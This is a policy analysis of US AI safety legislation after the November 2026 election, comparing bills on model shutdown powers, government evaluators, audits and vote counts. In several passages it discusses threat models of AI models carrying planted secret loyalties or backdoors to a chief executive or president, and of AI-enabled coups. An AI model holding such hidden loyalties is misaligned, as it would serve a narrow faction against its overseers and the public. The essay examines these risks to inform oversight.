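On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. They had turned it into a discussion draft by early December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills and the only one with sponsors from both parties.

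According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Evaluators might then discover the chief executive's private hacking model before he could use it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could also require companies to keep people involved in AI research. Those people might notice a loyalty planted in a model or refuse to help plant one.

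Neither the sponsors' announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' summary mentions secret loyalties or the government's own use of AI. The government's safety standards could presumably include a test for secret loyalties. But the evaluators would work for the executive branch, so Congress would need to add evaluators from the Government Accountability Office to look for loyalty to the president.

The bill's emergency power, which would let the executive halt models, would start almost at once, but most of the other safeguards would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those safeguards would apply from about July 2028.

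### Who could use each power, and who could stop them

Anthropic began circulating its own draft bill in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and a federal judge in Washington would have to order it, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The table compares this power with the others.

| Proposal | Who decides | What they must find | How a company can object |
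|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing run by the secretary; a court can review only the final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security secretary | A listed loss of control, or deaths or damage above a threshold | Starts with the secretary |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary | Serious and immediate danger | Sponsors promise "due process" |
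| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage | Before the judge |
| June 2026 executive order | Agencies, if the company agrees | Nothing | It can decline |

Anthropic's draft offers the best protection against a president who wants to punish a company, because a judge, whom the president cannot dismiss, has to agree first. This need not be much slower, since judges can act within hours when lives are at stake. However, Anthropic would be subject to the law it drafted, and critics quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* want stricter standards. The draft would also override some state laws.

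Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would give the executive more power than any proposal in the table. Hashim and colleagues report that it would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. An official who wants to suspend a model has to act and give reasons, but one who controls a license can often hurt a company just by delaying. A licensing system therefore needs a deadline after which a judge can order a decision.

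Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a framework, not yet a bill, that would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get approval from Congress every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). This would keep one official from shutting a company out, but if Congress gave its approval by passing a law, the president could veto it. Each company would also have an independent chief safety officer reporting to the board, and those reports might expose a chief executive who was acting alone.

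The executive branch can put pressure on a company without any of these bills. On June 12, export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Whether or not this was connected to the company's dispute with the Pentagon, it shows that officials can quickly take a company's best products off the market under existing law.

To limit this, the FRONTIER Act would make its own process the only way for any official, "including the President," to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. But officials could argue that this rule does not cover restrictions imposed for other stated reasons, such as keeping technology from China. To close the gap, Congress would have to require prompt court review whenever the government stops an American company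 from running its own model, whatever the stated reason.

### Early access under the June order

The executive order Trump signed in early June asks developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of government-approved partners for about two weeks while CAISI tested them. A White House official told reporters that "no such permission is required or granted," according to Lau and colleagues.

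Because the review is voluntary, officials do not have to find any danger, and there is no order to challenge in court. A company may still find it hard to refuse, especially after what happened to Anthropic.

The order could help catch a dangerous model early, but for up to a month it may also give the executive branch and its chosen partners AI that Congress, the courts, the states and the public do not have. The size of that advantage depends on how much better the new model is than the last one, particularly at hacking. Giving the Government Accountability Office access on the same day would let someone outside the executive branch see what the model could do.

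### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary alternative to legislation. Trump also wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire auditors. Companies can adopt these measures much sooner than Congress could require them, but the accord has no legal force, so nobody could sue a company for dismissing an auditor who had found that its AI was loyal to the president.

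## After the November 2026 election: which provisions have sponsors and which are blocked

On November 3, 2026, five weeks after Trump and the technology companies signed their accord, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats among the 435 members of the next House and 56 in the Senate, including two independents who vote with them. The 120th Congress begins on January 3, 2027. If a bill is still pending then, its sponsors will have to collect cosponsors again.

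Some of those sponsors are leaving Congress. Brad Finstad, whose bill on the Small Business Administration's use of AI passed the House in June, lost his House race, according to Profile's *демократы довели большинство в палате представителей США до максимума с 1990 года* (2026). Susan Collins, who helped lead the effort to strike the moratorium on state AI laws, lost her Senate seat in Maine, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, is joining the House. He wants independently verified safety standards and protection for AI whistleblowers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

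### The votes a bill needs

The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats vote yes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Four Republican senators could plausibly vote for some of these provisions. Josh Hawley, Katie Britt, James Lankford and Chuck Grassley have each sponsored a bill on testing, disclosure or whistleblowers. But none of those bills limits what a president may do with AI, and Lankford voted against the PREPARED bill, which would have set rules for federal agencies. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because it would take the votes of a quarter of Republican senators and more than a sixth of House Republicans.

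Trump will be in office throughout the new Congress. In a podcast interview before the election, he said "I'll become Mr. Veto" and that "at some point we'll probably make deals," according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). After the election, he said he had "total veto power" but was open to good ideas, Boston 25 News reported. He has encouraged companies to police themselves on AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

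Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, is unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise NDAA this year. The law firm Holland & Knight still considers enactment likely, probably after negotiators remove or change various partisan House provisions, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Congress overrode Trump's veto of the NDAA for fiscal 2021. That override is a useful precedent for limits on military AI, because one of Trump's objections was that the bill's limits on withdrawing troops from abroad infringed his powers as commander-in-chief. But members were saving a whole defense bill, and they might not override a veto of a separate bill on AI.

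### The committees and the new caucus

Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, which largely adopted his text in June, and Smith is in line to chair its House counterpart. The frontier AI bills go mainly to House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce, where the senior Democrats are Frank Pallone of New Jersey and Maria Cantwell, respectively. Cantwell's AI framework would require developers to report promptly when they lose control of an AI agent, according to Crowell & Moring. The firm names Mark Warner of Virginia as a possible chair of Senate Intelligence. Warner has proposed a different bill also called the SAFE AI Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead model testing.

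Nobody has yet promised to take up the PREPARED bill from its author, Gary Peters, who is retiring. The Senate committee that approved the bill will also need a new senior Democrat to replace him.

These assignments could change if the House creates a special panel on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule one out. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming chairs have since lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. A single panel could consider the Pentagon, the tax office and AI companies together, which would be useful because the danger involves all three. But it would probably need the existing committees' cooperation to get a bill to the floor.

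In November, more than two dozen House members also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. A caucus is an informal group that cannot approve bills or issue subpoenas, but it can help sponsors find partners. Beyer has already worked with partners on the nuclear launch bill and the SAFE AI Act, and Moran has done so on the AI Kill Switch Act. The caucus also plans to assess the causes of AI failures and inform Congress's response.

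Congressional committees can investigate agencies and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Robert Garcia of California, who expects to lead House Oversight, responded to the result with "LAWYER UP," NPR reported. Democrats plan to investigate how federal agencies use AI surveillance tools, according to Lau and colleagues. A subpoena could produce some of the records that Forethought wants agencies to log, if agencies kept them. The Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees, including the under secretaries who review autonomous weapons, though a president can temporarily fill some posts with acting officials.

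### Where each provision stands

Elissa Slotkin is the only sponsor named on the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), and a June summary lists no cosponsors. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, had three sponsors from each party in September. Crowell & Moring reports that it had 11 cosponsors by mid-November but doesn't give their parties.

In the table, D stands for Democrats, R for Republicans and I for independents. A dash means that no prominent opponent has emerged.

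| Provision | Highest stage | Sponsors | Chief opponents | Why it moved or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Enacted** | | | | |
| Notice to Congress when the Pentagon changes or waives its autonomous weapons policy | Law | Part of the NDAA | – | Leaves the Pentagon free to act |
| Human role in nuclear launches, as a policy statement | Law | Part of the NDAA; related House bill had 21 D, 5 R | – | Restated existing policy |
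| Safety rules for frontier developers | Law in three states | State legislators | White House | States acted while Congress did not |
| **Approved in committee** | | | | |
| Limits on military AI, including a binding nuclear ban | Senate committee, 2026 | Source bills all D; Republicans accepted the text | Administration | Close to existing policy; NDAA stalled over Iran and spending |
| Rules for AI in civilian agencies (PREPARED) | Senate committee, 2024 | 1 D, 1 R | Paul, Lankford and Rick Scott (R) | Congress ended before a floor vote |
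| **Introduced** | | | | |
| Audits and emergency orders (FRONTIER) | Both parties | 3 D, 3 R in September | Defenders of state laws | Sponsors split over preemption |
| Shutdown controls (AI Kill Switch) | Both parties | 1 D, 1 R at introduction | – | No committee vote by August |
| AI whistleblower protection | Both parties | R leads, D cosponsors | – | No committee vote by August |
| Ban on foreign adversaries' AI in agencies | Both parties | 2 D, 2 R leads | – | Aimed at China |
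| Disclosure by AI developers | Both parties | House: 2 D, 1 R; Senate: 2 D, 2 R | – | Recent bills with modest duties |
| Repeal of Trump's order on state AI laws | Introduced | 6 D | White House | No Republican sponsor |
| Consent of Congress to a nuclear first strike | Introduced | Almost all D | Most Republicans | Limits the president directly |
| Ban on superintelligence | Introduced | I and D leads | AI industry | Would stop the leading companies' main project |
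| **Drafted or signed** | | | | |
| Government evaluators inside AI companies (SAFE AI) | Discussion draft | 2 D, 1 R | – | Sponsors still seeking comments |
| Council of Europe convention | US signature, 2024 | Biden administration | – | No US ratification |
| **Voted down** | | | | |
| Ban on federal retaliation against AI companies that limit how customers use their products | Failed amendment, 2026 | D | Republicans | Party-line vote |
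| Ten-year suspension of state AI laws | Passed the House; Senate struck it 99–1 | R | Both parties | Offered no federal standard |
| **No bill found** | | | | |
| Approval of military AI actions by several people the president cannot dismiss | Published | None | – | No legislator has taken it up |
| Ban on secret loyalties | Published | None | – | No legislator has taken it up |
| Duty on government AI agents to obey the law | Published | None | – | No legislator has taken it up |
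| Logging and automatic flagging in civilian agencies | Published | None | – | No legislator has taken it up |

Sen. Brian Schatz of Hawaii sponsors the repeal bill, S. 4216. PolicyRisk (2026) lists five cosponsors, all Democrats. The Office of Sen. Brian Schatz (2026) presents the bill as a defense of states' right to regulate AI.

### A defeat and an empty record

Only one safeguard in the table was defeated in a recorded vote. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, wanted to amend the Defense Production Act so that no federal agency could punish a technology company for restricting how customers use its products, if the restrictions were meant to reduce risks to Americans. His amendment failed along party lines in March, according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026). That month the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, so a Republican who voted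 yes would have been rebuking the administration in the middle of a dispute. The vote is good evidence that Republicans would not do that, but weaker evidence about whether they would accept the same rule under another president.

A Republican bill would address a similar danger. Harriet Hageman's Preventing AI Censorship Act would let citizens sue when a federal employee coerces an AI company into limiting a model's answers in ways that violate the First Amendment, according to Steptoe. For example, a voter could sue if the White House pressed a company to make its chatbot refuse questions about a disputed election. Both this bill and Liccardo's amendment would restrain officials who pressure AI developers, although the bill protects users and the amendment protected companies. A combined version might attract sponsors from both parties.

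No one has introduced any of the four proposals at the bottom of the table, so none has been defeated. Legislators may have privately judged them hopeless, but it is just as likely that few have heard of them, and someone would have to introduce one to find out.

### Do sponsors from both parties help?

The best evidence is about legislators rather than bills. *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman, 2022) covers members of both chambers from 1973 to 2016. For each member in each two-year Congress, it averages the share of cosponsors from the other party across the member's bills. It then compares this figure with a score for how far those bills advanced, where the average score is 1.

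The comparison follows the same legislators over time and controls for factors such as seniority, committee chairs and majority status. When a member's share of opposite-party cosponsors rose by one standard deviation, about 19 percentage points, the member's effectiveness score rose by 0.08 in the House and 0.06 in the Senate. That makes the member 6 to 8 percent more effective than average. The benefit did not shrink noticeably as the parties became more polarized, and majority-party members also benefited.

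The benefit of bipartisan cosponsorship peaked when about half the cosponsors came from each party. A drop of one standard deviation from the average went with a fall in effectiveness of 22 percent in the House and 16 percent in the Senate, while an equal rise went with gains of only 8 and 4 percent.

By this measure, the FRONTIER Act was almost ideal at introduction, because three of Jay Obernolte's five original cosponsors (60 percent) were Democrats. Lieu's 2023 nuclear bill had 20 percent from the other party, and Schatz's repeal bill has none. Slotkin's bill would not count, because Harbridge-Yong and colleagues leave out bills without cosponsors. Yet a version of Slotkin's limits has passed a committee, while the FRONTIER Act has not.

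Limits on military AI could pass as part of the defense bill. The Niskanen Center found that over the past 30 years, Congress enacted more bills on trade, immigration and housing as parts of other bills than on their own. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues found similar results on cosponsors when they gave legislators credit for text that became law this way, so cosponsors may also help a provision pass inside a larger bill.

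However, the study cannot show that two Republican cosponsors would raise a particular bill's chances by 8 percent, because members may attract cosponsors from the other party when they choose easier subjects that year. Harbridge-Yong also cautions that some legislators, particularly conservatives who want smaller government, benefit when nothing passes (Vanderbilt University, 2023).

The findings apply least well to bills that restrain a sitting president. The data end before Trump took office, and the study does not separate such bills from those on farming or highways. A Republican who cosponsors a farm bill with a Democrat risks little, but one who cosponsors a bill limiting a Republican president's control of armed drones may face the president's anger and a primary challenge, and might have to vote to override a veto. Judging by the bills on nuclear first use and the use of troops at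 home, few Republicans are likely to take that risk while their party holds the White House. Sponsors might do better with a law that takes effect in January 2029, because neither party can be sure now whose president it would bind.

### The case against new limits

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and FRONTIER Act sponsor, warned that America could "regulate ourselves into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws," according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Anyone worried about coups has reason to take this argument seriously, because rules that protected Congress from American generals would help little if China's army automated first and could coerce the United States.

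Some rules would slow the United States in that race more than others. Requiring months of testing before the Pentagon could use a new model might slow it a great deal. A ban on building secret loyalties into models would hardly slow an honest developer. Audits would take some time, but they might also find Chinese backdoors. Requiring several people to approve the use of armed drones in American cities would not delay a strike in the Pacific.

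The argument from presidential command is harder to answer. Voters choose the president, and the Constitution makes him commander-in-chief. If a judge and a governor had to approve his orders, people whom the nation had not elected could overrule him. They could also help a coup by withholding approval. Suppose a general seized the Capitol and the president needed three of five approvals to send drones against him. If two approvers were too frightened to agree and a third sympathized with the general, the order would fail and the elected government could be left defenseless.

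Congress has constitutional authority to make rules for the armed forces and to decide what they may buy, but the courts have never ruled on a statute that gives outsiders a veto over a president's use of a weapon. A narrow law would have the best chance of being upheld. It could cover only AI forces used inside the country and leave human soldiers under the president's ordinary command, so that he could still use them to retake the Capitol.

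Companies and some legislators also want uniform federal rules. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would prevent a patchwork of state requirements for transparency, audits and reports of catastrophic risk. Fifty audits of the same model would waste money and the time of scarce skilled auditors. But Celeste Maloy, also a Republican, praised the SAFE AI Act because it "leaves room for Utah and other states," according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. A federal law could accept one audit for all the states and still let each state's attorney general sue over it.

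### Who pays for the campaign

Some opponents say a small network of wealthy donors has manufactured the demand for AI regulation. They usually mean Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its published grants include large sums for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and for the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Politico reported in 2023 that Horizon was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies.

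The charge is partly true of the experts and staff who advise Congress, but much less convincing about the sponsors. Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley would be suspicious of technology companies without a foundation's influence. The grants also don't show that anyone paid for a particular clause in a bill.

AI companies are donors too. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear so that regulation would hurt its competitors. Anthropic's leaders rejected the accusation and pointed to policies on which they agreed with the administration. In February 2026, the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The group's leaders are two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson, who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Republican Chris Stewart.

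In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, the group that helped develop the 2024 nuclear provision, for information about its funding and any links to Elon Musk. Encode said Musk did not fund it and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate critics.

The other side has at least as much money, so large donations are not a reason to discount only one position. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

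### What voters were asked

According to an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in choosing a candidate for Congress. Lau and colleagues attribute a similar finding to NBC. Because the question combined AI and data centers, the result doesn't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of rogue AI. Data centers may account for much of the result, since voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them.

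An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 percent of Americans think AI has been developing "too fast." This suggests public support for slowing AI development, but a company that developed AI more slowly could still build a model loyal to its chief executive.

Neither question mentions coups, hidden loyalties or the government's own use of AI. AP also reports that the public overwhelmingly wants the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Someone who wants that may be content for the president alone to hold that control, or may want Congress and the courts to have a say. A pollster could find out by asking whether a president should need anyone else's approval to use armed AI systems inside the United States. Ideally, half the respondents would be asked about a president from their own party and half about one from the other party.
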